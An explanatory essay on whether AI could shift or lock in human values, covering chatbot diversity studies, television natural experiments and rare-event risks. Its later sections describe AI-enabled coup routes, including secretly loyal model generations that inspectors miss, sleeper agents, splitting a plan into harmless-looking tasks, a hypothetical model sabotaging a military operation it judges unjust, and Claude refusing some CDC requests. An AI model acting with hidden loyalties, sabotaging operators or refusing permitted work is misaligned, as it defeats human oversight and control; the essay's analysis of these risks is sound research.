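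The instructions probably caused some of the convergence. They described the authority to the artificial people as an expert, limited their opinions to fewer than ten words and required an "unambiguous stance". They also required the authority to choose one of the existing opinions. Nobody received new evidence during the simulation, whereas real users can read a newspaper or ignore the chatbot. The simulation usefully illustrates the hypothesis but is poor evidence about people.

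### Diversity in real ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that gave users free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their chats. Their version contained 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year, starting in April 2023. They reasoned that if the loop exists, users' messages should become less diverse, especially after OpenAI replaces a model with a version trained on newer human data.

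They had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, then sorted 5.4 million of these into a tree, with similar concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis covered only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

Diversity was measured by comparing pairs of concepts from users' messages and finding the smallest branch of a concept tree that contained both. "Baptism" and "communion" might share a small branch, while "baptism" and "income tax" might have only the trunk in common. The score is 1 if the concepts are completely unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. The scale is logarithmic, so if the tree had a million concepts and the smallest branch shared by each pair had a thousand, the score would be 0.5.

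On this measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards after all three updates that Qiu and colleagues could test, one to GPT-4 and two to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The result for the later GPT-3.5 update was less reliable because it depended on how they measured diversity, and one alternative measure pointed to an increase.

Over the whole period, the diversity of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have discovered more uses for the models, but they can't fully explain the difference.

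They also followed the most active 1% of users to see whether individuals changed. After adjusting for language, time and other factors, they found that each additional update was associated with lower diversity on all six measures. Only two of these results were statistically significant, and the main one narrowly missed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.07).

### Other explanations for the drops

A change in who was using the site could explain part of the overall decline. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot in 2024. How people used Copilot overall changed considerably, mostly because new users had different habits, and individual users changed very little. In WildChat, which Hicke and Tomlinson also analysed, the share of conversations in which users asked for a piece of writing rose from 23% to 55%. A shift like that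 could change which concepts appear in people's messages without anyone changing their mind.

They also found that WildChat isn't typical of ordinary use. It contains many automated requests, and even its occasional users resemble Copilot's most active ones. Qiu and colleagues removed many of the automated requests, but they couldn't make the remaining users representative.

A gradual change in users wouldn't easily explain why the trend turned at the time of an update, but a sharp turn wouldn't prove that there is a loop. If a new version gave a narrower range of answers, users might mention fewer concepts in their follow-up messages, even if OpenAI had never trained the model on users' opinions. This would show that AI influences users, as in the experiment where a writing assistant made Indian and American essays more alike, but not that users' opinions influence the AI in return.

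Switching models can also disrupt people's habits. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) found in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* that WildChat users settled into fixed ways of phrasing requests within a few conversations. But when 246 of them switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing moved away from its old pattern, as if they were exploring again. This suggests that a new model doesn't always narrow what people do. It doesn't directly contradict Qiu and colleagues, because these users had chosen a different model and the study measured phrasing rather than topics.

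The most serious problem is that the diversity score measures what people talk about, not what they believe. People who support the death penalty and people who oppose it will mention many of the same concepts. The score could therefore fall even if people disagreed as much as ever, or stay the same even if everyone came to agree. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

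### Assistants that hold people to their past values

A loop can also form between one person and an assistant that remembers them. Suppose the woman with the sore knee spends ten years asking an assistant how to get promoted. Then her father falls ill, and she starts to care more about her family. The assistant still infers from its record of her that her career comes first, so it keeps presenting her choices in terms of her career, and each conversation pulls her back a little towards her old priorities.

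Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this at Google DeepMind. In the model, a person's values move towards whatever suits their current circumstances, but also towards the assistant's picture of them. The assistant keeps updating this picture to match the person's actual values. If circumstances change steadily, the person's values always lag a little behind, and the assistant multiplies that lag by

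1 + (strength of the assistant's pull ÷ speed of its updates)

Both quantities default to 0.1 in the paper, which makes the lag twice as long as it would be without an assistant. The lag would be only 1.2 times as long if the assistant updated at a speed of 0.5, but six times as long at 0.02. Fast updating can therefore prevent most of the problem but not all of it, because the assistant always learns from what the person used to value. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that very fast updating could make the system swing back and forth.

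They then simulated sudden changes in circumstances. People whose assistants had a weak pull adapted quickly. Those whose assistants had a strong pull kept values that no longer suited their situation, and kept using the assistant because it still agreed with them. The paper calls this a "trust trap". Sycophancy makes it harder to escape because users are less likely to notice that the assistant's picture of them is out of date.

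The effect could slow change across a society. If institutions respond to what people value, and assistants hold people to their past values, institutions will also adapt more slowly, which will give people less reason to change.

These results seem to conflict with those of Acemoglu and colleagues, who found that fast updating does harm. But people in their model receive evidence only once, so an AI that updates quickly mostly repeats what people already believe. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, circumstances keep changing and people keep learning from them, so an assistant that updates slowly becomes out of date. A real chatbot that serves millions of people in a changing world could have both problems.

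Holding people to their past values would also protect them from value drift, which could be good. In the model, people are better off when they adapt to current conditions. But if a society were turning against a minority's rights, an assistant that reminded people of their earlier commitments might do some good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish harmful from beneficial change.

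This kind of lock-in also wouldn't necessarily make people more alike. If every assistant preserved its own user's values, people who disagreed would go on disagreeing. They would become more similar if the assistants also promoted values chosen by the company. In the model, those values pull different groups together even when the groups have little contact. A company that relies on written principles instead of users' ratings might therefore weaken the loop that Qiu and colleagues describe, but gain more influence over users' values.

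All of this comes from equations and simulations. Tomašev and colleagues chose the number for the strength of an assistant's pull, and nobody has measured that strength in real users.

### What would confirm or refute the loop

To confirm the loop, researchers would need to show that models and users influence each other and that the effect compounds. Qiu and colleagues point out that companies are in the best position to do this because they have the data and can run experiments on their own chatbots.

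To test whether models influence users, a company could give a new version to a random half of its users and keep the other half on the old one for several months. Both groups would fill in Schwartz's values questionnaire before and after. If the update narrows people's values, those who received it should become more alike than those who didn't. Outside researchers could run a smaller test with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers, which Qiu and colleagues also suggest.

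To test whether users influence models, researchers could ask each new version of a model the same questions about values. They could then check whether its answers had moved towards what users were writing before it was trained, or only towards the company's written principles.

The hardest thing to show is that the effects compound. To test this, a company could train two series of small models, one on text and ratings from people who rarely use AI, and the other on data from regular users of the previous model in the series. If the effects compound, the second series should become more one-sided with each generation. If both series stay about the same, compounding probably adds little to the influence that a single model already has.

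Researchers could also test the existing result without new data by looking for equally sharp drops in diversity on dates when OpenAI changed nothing. If such drops are common, those after the three updates are very weak evidence that the updates reduced diversity. Researchers could also measure the opinions people express in WildChat, rather than just the topics they mention, and check whether the same users come to agree with each other over time.

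People may agree because the evidence is good, so agreement alone wouldn't prove lock-in. The shared belief would also have to withstand strong evidence against it. Individuals' beliefs, at least, don't seem that resistant yet, since evidence from a chatbot could still weaken Americans' belief in conspiracy theories.

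## What decades of entertainment television did to values

Most experiments on AI last minutes or weeks, so they can't show whether small influences build up over a generation. Researchers have followed the effects of television for much longer. Italian towns that got a TV network showing soap operas, quiz shows and cartoons a few years before other towns were still voting slightly differently from them more than 20 years later. Studies in Brazil and India link television to smaller families and less tolerance of wife-beating. The evidence is better for changes in behaviour and attitudes than for changes in values.

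### Why a hill can stand in for an experiment

People who watch a lot of television differ from people who don't in age, income and much else, so researchers can learn little about television's effects by simply comparing the two groups. They also can't randomly assign families to watch 20 years of soap operas, so they look for a natural experiment, an accident that divides people almost at random.

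Suppose two neighbouring towns are alike, except that a hill blocks the signal from the nearest transmitter to one of them. The first town gets a new channel in 1982, and the town behind the hill gets it in 1988. The hill has nothing to do with politics, so if the towns voted alike before 1982 and differently afterwards, television is a plausible cause. The comparison fails if the broadcaster went first to places that were already changing, perhaps because advertisers wanted to reach richer towns.

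### Berlusconi's channels and later elections

Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, studied Mediaset, the commercial network the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built in the early 1980s, largely by buying existing stations. In 1985 about half of Italians could get a good signal, and by the end of 1990 nearly all could. Berlusconi didn't found his political party, Forza Italia, until December 1993, so the 1985 transmitter sites were probably not chosen to win votes.

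Mediaset's early programmes had almost no political content. Durante and colleagues found from old newspaper listings that light entertainment filled 63% of its airtime between 1983 and 1987, and films another 27%. The state broadcaster, RAI, gave 34% of its airtime to news and 22% to education. Mediaset introduced news programmes only in 1991, when almost everyone could already receive its channels.

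For about 7,500 municipalities, the researchers calculated how strong Mediaset's signal was in 1985 and how strong it would have been without hills or other obstacles. They then compared places within the same electoral district and local job market. Richer and better-educated towns still had slightly stronger signals, but adjusting for this hardly changed the result.

The table shows how many percentage points Forza Italia gained where the 1985 signal was one standard deviation stronger, according to a 2017 draft by Durante and colleagues.

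| Election | Gain for Forza Italia |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.85 |
| 1996 | 0.71 |
| 2001 | 0.83 |
| 2006 | 0.95 |
| 2008 | 1.02 |
| 2013 | 0.20 (could be chance) |

In 2013 the same places gave 0.52 points more to the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by a former comedian.

Between 1976 and 1992, places with stronger signals voted much like the others, which makes the comparison more convincing. It also means Mediaset was on air for a decade without visibly affecting elections, until its youngest viewers began to reach voting age and a party appeared that suited its audience.

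The effect is less than one point, but it reflects only about three extra years of access. If each year of access had the same effect, which is a big assumption, Forza Italia would have done about 1.5 points worse in 1994 without any entertainment television in the 1980s. The researchers estimate that Berlusconi's coalition would have won 18 fewer seats.

Hardly any AI experiment could detect a shift this small. For a party with a fifth of the vote, 0.85 percentage points is an effect size (*d*) of about 0.02. By the rule of thumb for feed experiments, a study would need roughly 35,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

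### What changed in Italian viewers

The effect came mainly from the youngest and oldest viewers. In surveys, a stronger signal raised the chance of voting for Forza Italia by 7.8 percentage points among people who were under 10 in 1985, and by 9.8 points among those who were 55 or over. People of other ages showed no significant effect.

These figures may be too high, because the average effect in the same surveys is 2.9 points, more than three times the estimate from actual votes. The researchers' explanation, that children and older people watched the most television, also fits only loosely, because people aged 10 to 24 watched about as much as people over 55.

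The children seem to have lost some skills and some interest in public life. As adults, they scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy and a fifth of a standard deviation lower in literacy, although the literacy result is less certain. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics. Durante and colleagues cite a similar natural experiment in Norway, where children with access to entertainment television later did worse on military service tests.

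Older viewers had become attached to Mediaset's channels. Once Mediaset had news programmes, which favoured Berlusconi, these viewers were 16.6 points more likely to rely on them. The effect on this group was still present in 2008 because entertainment had led them to a news source that kept influencing them, not because they were still influenced by the memory of a 1984 quiz show. X's algorithm similarly led people to accounts they kept following.

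Neither explanation requires a change in values. *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019), the American Economic Association's article on the study, says survey data didn't show viewers becoming more conservative. The two parties that gained disagreed on many issues, but both used simple language and attacked established politicians. Viewers may have come to prefer that style without caring any more or less about security, equality or tradition.

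In *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Angelucci and De Sio (2023) report that early access to Mediaset affected value orientations measured in a 2006 survey, and that these effects were larger and more reliable than the political ones. They suggest that the programmes promoted particular values rather than making viewers less capable.

This is the most direct evidence from television that entertainment can shift values for decades. But it comes from a single survey, and both studies rely on where people had early access, so a hidden difference between those places could distort both results. It also doesn't rule out a loss of skills, since the same programmes could have shifted values and reduced skills.

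### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) studies fertility, a more personal matter than voting. The Globo network made nearly all of Brazil's *novelas*, or soap operas, and reached different parts of the country at different times. The families in them were much smaller than real Brazilian families.

La Ferrara and colleagues used census data from 1970 to 1991 and found that women in areas with Globo's signal had significantly lower fertility. The effect was strongest among poorer women and among women in the middle and later part of their childbearing years, which suggests that women were stopping having children earlier rather than delaying their first.

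The researchers found no sign that the result arose because Globo reached places where birth rates were already falling. Patterns in the names parents chose for their children, and differences in what the *novelas* showed, suggest that the stories themselves mattered, and not only some other effect of television, such as giving couples something else to do in the evening.

A smaller family is a change in behaviour, and several motives could produce it. Some women may have come to value independence more. Others may have wanted fewer children all along and learned from television that this was normal. Still others may have cared about family as much as ever but wanted to spend more on each child. Birth records don't show which motive led to the change. Whatever the motive, the effect on a family lasts even if the mother later changes her mind.

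### Cable television and attitudes in rural India

In *The Power of TV* (2009), Robert Jensen and Emily Oster used a survey that asked about attitudes directly. It covered 180 villages in each of three years, starting in 2001. Cable television arrived in 21 of the villages during the study, 91 already had it, and 68 never got it.

The survey asked women whether it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife in six situations, such as when she neglected the children or cooked badly. After cable arrived, women accepted beating in 0.16 fewer situations on average, equivalent to about one woman in six dropping one situation. They were also 8 percentage points more likely to have a say in major household purchases. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* (2007), also reports that women became less likely to want their next child to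 be a boy.

*All You Need is Cable TV?* (Iversen and Palmer-Jones, 2018) reanalysed the data and reproduced most of these results. But it found almost no effect on attitudes to beating among women with no education, who made up 53.8% of the sample. This doesn't rule out television as the cause, because those women watched less of it.

They also found that Jensen and Oster had misdescribed one of the six situations. Jensen and Oster described it as a wife whose family hadn't given the expected money or jewellery, but interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money. Without that question, the effect fell from 0.16 to 0.11 situations and was only marginally significant.

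Iversen and Palmer-Jones also ran a test that matters more for values. When they counted only women who rejected beating in all six situations, cable had no effect. Women became less accepting of beating for bad cooking but not for suspected infidelity, which looks more like a change in some attitudes than a change in a value. If they had come to value equality or physical safety more, one might expect them to reject beating in every situation.

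Berk Özler, a World Bank economist, defended the original study in *How scientific are scientific replications?* He accused Iversen and Palmer-Jones of data mining in an earlier version of their replication, which split the sample in so many ways that some differences could easily have arisen by chance. Jensen and Oster replied that only one of 18 ways of constructing the measure made their result statistically insignificant. 3ie, the organisation behind the replication, wrote on the World Bank's blog that the replication neither proved nor disproved the original findings.

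Özler's defence is fairly convincing on whether women's answers changed, but it doesn't establish why. The answers changed within a year of cable's arrival, so something else that reached the villages then, such as a new road, could have contributed. Women may also have learned from television which answers sounded modern, without changing their private opinions.

If the attitudes did change, few people would object. The women hadn't chosen this influence, but many would probably endorse its result on reflection, so it wouldn't clearly count as worrying value drift. Italians who lost some of their numeracy because they watched cartoons would be less likely to approve.

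### Are these just the effects that got published?

Journals may favour striking results and leave studies of channels that changed nothing unpublished. This is a particular concern for the Indian study because only 21 villages gained cable. Iversen and Palmer-Jones used simulations to show that a survey of this size would usually miss effects as small as those the study reported. Any effect that such a survey does find is more likely to be false or exaggerated.

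Iversen and Palmer-Jones point to Indian research from the 1980s that conflicts with Jensen and Oster's findings, including work on serials designed to improve attitudes towards women. Studies of programmes meant to encourage good behaviour in children and teenagers have had ambiguous results. Iversen and Palmer-Jones also cite a 2010 review in which DellaVigna and Gentzkow write that even when television's influence is convincingly estimated, the effects may not occur elsewhere, last long or hold up against competing messages.

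The Italian study answers some of this. It covers thousands of municipalities and follows the effect for decades, during which every town eventually got the same channels. Comparing only neighbouring towns gave estimates of 0.58 to 0.83 points, close to the main result. The five elections aren't independent tests, though, since many of the same people voted in all of them. Researchers also probably checked how Mediaset's viewers voted only because its owner, Berlusconi, became prime minister.

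The three studies therefore make it likely that entertainment can have lasting effects, but they can't show how often it does.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like Mediaset in the 1980s, an AI company could affect its users' outlook without trying to. In both cases, a few suppliers reach a very large audience. Assistants answer each person differently, but millions of those answers come from the same model, and models from rival companies can lean the same way, as they did in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. If they all lean towards achievement, they might affect users somewhat as a *novela* in which every family is small affects its viewers.

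The Italian results also suggest that AI researchers may be studying the wrong age group. Most of the experiments on AI and opinions recruited adults, but in Italy the loss of skills appeared only in people who were exposed to entertainment television as young children. If AI has a similar effect, it may not show up until today's children are old enough to vote.

However, television gave everyone in its audience the same story, whereas an assistant that mirrors its users may not shift their average values at all. Television also gave people something to talk about. In India, some attitudes shifted even among women without a television at home, who may have watched elsewhere or picked up new ideas from neighbours. A private chat with an assistant is less likely to change what a whole village considers normal.

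Exposure differs too. Italians watched nearly three hours of television a day in 1983, whereas most American adults still don't use a chatbot every day. An assistant could still have more influence per minute, because people consult it when they are about to decide something and it can respond to their objections. Television has neither advantage, so its record doesn't set an upper limit on how much AI could change values.

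AI's long-term effects will also be harder to measure. Durante and colleagues could reconstruct what Mediaset showed from old newspapers, but most conversations with chatbots are private. Chatbots also became available in much of the world at almost the same time, so there are few places without access to use for comparison. Researchers might instead compare schools that adopt an assistant in different years, if a lottery or a delayed delivery decided which schools got it first.

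## Coups, crises and military use: the case for rare events

The best argument for worrying more about rare, high-stakes uses of AI is that one event could decide whose values shape a country's institutions, and that AI might then keep those values in place far longer than any past regime could. A group that seized power could replace the country's schoolbooks within a year, while a few extra years of entertainment television moved Italian elections by about one percentage point. Most of the argument's strength depends on the claim that AI could make those values last, which is less certain than the claim that one event could put them in place.

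There is also much less data on rare events than on everyday use. Nobody has yet used AI to overthrow a government, so the case relies on older crises and on reasoning about what AI could do. The closest thing to a current example is a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

### Crises that turned on a refusal

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite alert that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Protocol required him to report the attack, and MacAskill and Davidson think a report would very likely have led to full retaliation. He correctly judged that the alert was a false alarm and didn't pass it on.

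In 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow ordered a special forces unit, Alpha Group, to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. Their refusal didn't change what anyone valued that day, but if the commanders had obeyed, the plotters might have controlled schools and newspapers for years.

MacAskill and Davidson expect AI systems to take part in almost all of the world's most important decisions, including by advising political leaders and possibly by helping to run armed forces. An AI system could then face a decision like Petrov's or Alpha Group's.

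Copies of an AI model tend to behave more alike than people do. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each has an even chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is 1 in 1,024. If ten copies of one model hold those posts and receive the same order, they will probably all make the same choice, so the chance that all ten obey could be close to one in two. Real commanders influence each other, which makes the gap smaller. Still, whoever trains the model could make the copies almost certain to refuse or almost certain to obey, years before anyone gives the order.

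It isn't obvious what they should choose. A system that dismissed alerts too readily could ignore a real attack, and one that refused orders too readily could fail to defend an elected government. MacAskill and Davidson claim only that the choice matters a great deal, not that an "ethical" AI is always better than an obedient one.

They give the example of a general who tells an AI system to make a new regiment loyal to the general alone and capable of breaking the law. A model that follows the law itself, but has no rule against building systems that don't, might comply. Another model could look identical in ordinary use but recognise the plan, refuse and alert the authorities.

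### How a small group could seize power with AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines this risk in detail. Forethought, a research nonprofit, also published MacAskill and Davidson's paper, and much of the case for rare events comes from its researchers.

Their starting point is that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI that could replace these people would remove that check.

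The simplest route to a coup is open loyalty to a leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival power rushes to buy robots that replace soldiers. Nobody has to be planning a coup at this point. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey.

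The head of an AI company could also tell its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to them. Each generation could pass this loyalty on to the next, and the army might eventually use some of these systems. Military inspectors might miss the loyalty even in careful tests, particularly if the company's AI was much more capable than their own. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But Forethought wrote in 2025 that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing would still be very difficult.

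A few people could also gain sole access to the best AI. They might use it to design weapons, hack the army's robots or plan a more traditional coup. They wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

Strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little after any of these coups, because the new rulers could use AI to replace the strikers and even the allies who had helped with the coup.

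These scenarios require AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as weapons design and military strategy. The first two also require governments or armies to use it widely. Forethought's researchers think precautions could make the risk very low. They recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers, that no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that outside experts check models for secret loyalties. A powerful leader could remove some of these safeguards while preparing a coup, but removing them all would be harder.

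### How the winners could make their values last

Rulers have often tried to fix what their subjects believe. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that such efforts have usually not lasted because rulers die, can't choose their successors' values and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after death. AI might remove all three limits.

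MacAskill's main example involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can. A government that already dominated the world could use it to preserve a constitution indefinitely, as follows:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal.
2. Build all police and military robots to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear.
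3. Store copies of the AGI in several places, so that nobody can easily destroy it.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that newer versions haven't drifted from its goals.

The last step would be a bit like asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of leaving judges to argue about it.

A regime could also change what people want. Schools do this imperfectly, and Schwartz thinks temperament limits how far any upbringing can change someone's values. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks technology may eventually let people choose their children's preferences too. A dictatorship with this power wouldn't need to spy on its citizens, since they would sincerely support it. They might still support it after learning how it had chosen their values, so asking for their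 informed endorsement would no longer reveal a problem.

The new rulers wouldn't need all of this technology on the first day. If they can secure their power for ten years, they might use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Some invented figures illustrate how a regime could last. If it faces a 10% chance of collapse every ten years, its chance of surviving 1,270 years is about 1 in 650,000. If the first period is ten years and each later one is twice as long as the last, with the same 10% risk in each, the regime has to survive only seven periods to reach 1,270 years, and its chance of doing so is about 48%. Even this regime would almost certainly fall eventually. To have a good chance of lasting forever, it would also have to keep reducing the risk in each period. If that risk started at 10% and halved each time,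 the regime would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

MacAskill argues that history could settle into one state even though it has never stood still for long, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. He also points out that force has already ended some belief systems. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

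The Cathars are good evidence that a value system can be lost permanently. They are weaker evidence that the winners can keep their own values fixed, since Catholicism has changed a lot since 1350. The plan for an AGI-enforced constitution also depends on its makers being able to give an AGI exactly the goals they want and check that it keeps them. If they can't, the coup leaders could lose power to their own AI.

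MacAskill isn't certain that any of this will happen. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, about how good the long-term future will be. Most of that reduction would come from something other than human extinction or an AI takeover. A coup is one possible source, but a treaty that AGI enforces or the way countries divide up resources in space could have a similar effect.

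### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government and Anthropic are already fighting in court over who sets the limits on the company's model, Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can kill without a person approving each attack.

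In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't anticipate how much surveillance AI would make possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

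The government's argument has some force. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a company that could stop a military operation would have a lot of power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the Pentagon, rather than private companies, makes military decisions. But Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said Anthropic told the department in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company during an operation to get permission for an exception to either limit. Even a short delay could lead to deaths in a fast-moving war.

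However, the two limits existed only in the contract. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and couldn't change the model or shut it down once the Pentagon was using it. If an official had broken the contract, Anthropic might never have found out.

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the dispute went to two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that its wider measures were "illegal and baseless". The evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk. Michael wrote of their contract talks, "I think we are very close here."

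On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the same two judges had suggested at a hearing in May that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the company might be reason enough for the designation.

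The majority's concern seems to conflict with Lin's finding that Anthropic couldn't shut down a deployed model, but a model can also refuse a request because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the CDC, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A similar refusal during a battle would be much more serious.

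On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

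Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On the other side, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

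This dispute involved surveillance and autonomous weapons, two of the uses that most worry Forethought's researchers, although nobody was attempting a coup. A contract for "all lawful uses" works best when people agree on what the law allows. In a constitutional crisis they might disagree, and the army's AI would have to follow someone's interpretation.

### Would competition erase a designer's choices?

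MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the objection that, even if crises matter enormously, an AI company may have little say over how its models behave in one. Customers may prefer models that do whatever they ask, so a company whose model often refuses could lose business. Other companies may let customers adjust a model's character. In either case, the original designers' preferences would matter less.

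Users can also get around a model's character. Someone who wants to seize power will probably ignore its objections, split the plan into harmless-looking tasks or retrain the model. Leaders of AI companies may not need to do any of this, because their companies often have internal versions with few safeguards.

The Pentagon dispute somewhat supports this objection. Anthropic insisted on two limits, and the government turned to suppliers that hadn't asked for them. A large customer can therefore put pressure on a company over a rare use long before any crisis.

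MacAskill and Davidson reply that competition leaves companies a lot of room to choose how their AIs behave. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already behave differently, and all have plenty of users. Only a few companies may be competing when the most powerful systems arrive, or one may be so far ahead that it faces little competition. AI may also improve too quickly for the market to punish choices that make only a small difference to profits. Users' instructions also leave room for different behavior, because people often don't know exactly what they want. Someone with no firm views on an election might accept several different kinds of help in deciding how to vote.

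Their best reply is that a company may have more freedom over how its model handles rare events than over how flattering the model is. Users test a model's everyday behaviour millions of times a day, and the company soon hears about it if the model is rude or won't write an email. Hardly any customer will ever see how the model responds to an attempted coup, so the company could train it to refuse to help with one at almost no commercial cost.

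The same lack of testing makes the freedom harder to use well. A company that wants its model to refuse an illegal order can try thousands of invented crises, but it can't be sure the model will behave the same way in a real one. Mistakes in everyday use are much easier to find and correct.

MacAskill and Davidson think the expectations people form early on could also last, and that companies and lawmakers would then adapt to them. If people get used to assistants that refuse to help with serious wrongdoing, they may be horrified by one that doesn't. If they come to see AI as a tool like a hammer, they may accept a model that helps with anything legal.

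They also suggest that companies and governments agree on rules before a crisis, which they call "compromise alignment". In one of their scenarios, a model with a strong conscience sabotages a military operation it considers unjust. The president calls the model an ideological weapon and switches to a competitor's purely obedient one. If both political parties had helped write the model's rules, the army would have known in advance what it would refuse to do. The Pentagon dispute involved no sabotage, but it might also have been less bitter if Congress had already decided who could use AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

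The objection about competition concerns how much designers can help. Even if they have no influence over how AI behaves in a coup, the coup could still change whose values count. There would be less reason to work on the model's character and more reason to work on laws and on who commands the robots.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Nobody knows how likely an AI-enabled coup is or how much everyday AI use changes people's values. The figures below are invented, but they show which assumptions matter most.

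Suppose everyday use pushes a population's average ranking of some value by 0.02 standard deviations a year, always in the same direction. A share *r* of the accumulated change carries over from each year to the next. The total is 0.02 after one year, 0.02 + 0.02*r* after two, and 0.02 + 0.02*r* + 0.02*r*² after three. For any yearly push *e*, it approaches

*e* ÷ (1 − *r*)

The table shows the total, in standard deviations, when *e* is 0.02.

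| Share carried over each year (*r*) | After 30 years | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.52 | 2.00 |

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a coup in the first year shifts the same ranking by 2 standard deviations, and that the shift lasts. The expected shift is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. The eventual effect of everyday use is smaller than this if half of each year's total carries over to the next, equal if 80% does (*r* = 0.8), and four times as large if 95% does. The yearly push and the chance of a coup are the same in all three cases, so the difference comes only from how much of the everyday effect persists.

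The coup's effect also has to last. If 95% of it survived each year and nothing renewed it, a shift of 2 would shrink to about 0.43 after 30 years, so the expected shift would be only 0.02. Everyday use would have reached 0.31 by then because it adds a new push every year. On these numbers, the case for rare events looks weak unless something kept renewing the coup's effect, such as control of schools or of AI.

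But it seems strange to treat a coup and everyday use as equally bad just because both have an expected shift of 0.1 standard deviations. For the coup, that average comes from a 5% chance of a shift of 2 standard deviations and a 95% chance of no shift. If values follow a bell curve, a shift of 2 would move the average person to about the 98th percentile of the original population, while an everyday shift of 0.1 would move them to about the 54th.

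People also have more chances to reverse a gradual change. Suppose everyday use would shift values by 0.4 in total, but there is an 80% chance that people notice and undo all of it. The expected shift falls to 0.08, slightly less than the coup's 0.1. The victors of a coup might prevent anyone from undoing the changes they made. But everyday change could also become hard to reverse, for instance if feedback between models and users left few people still holding the older view.

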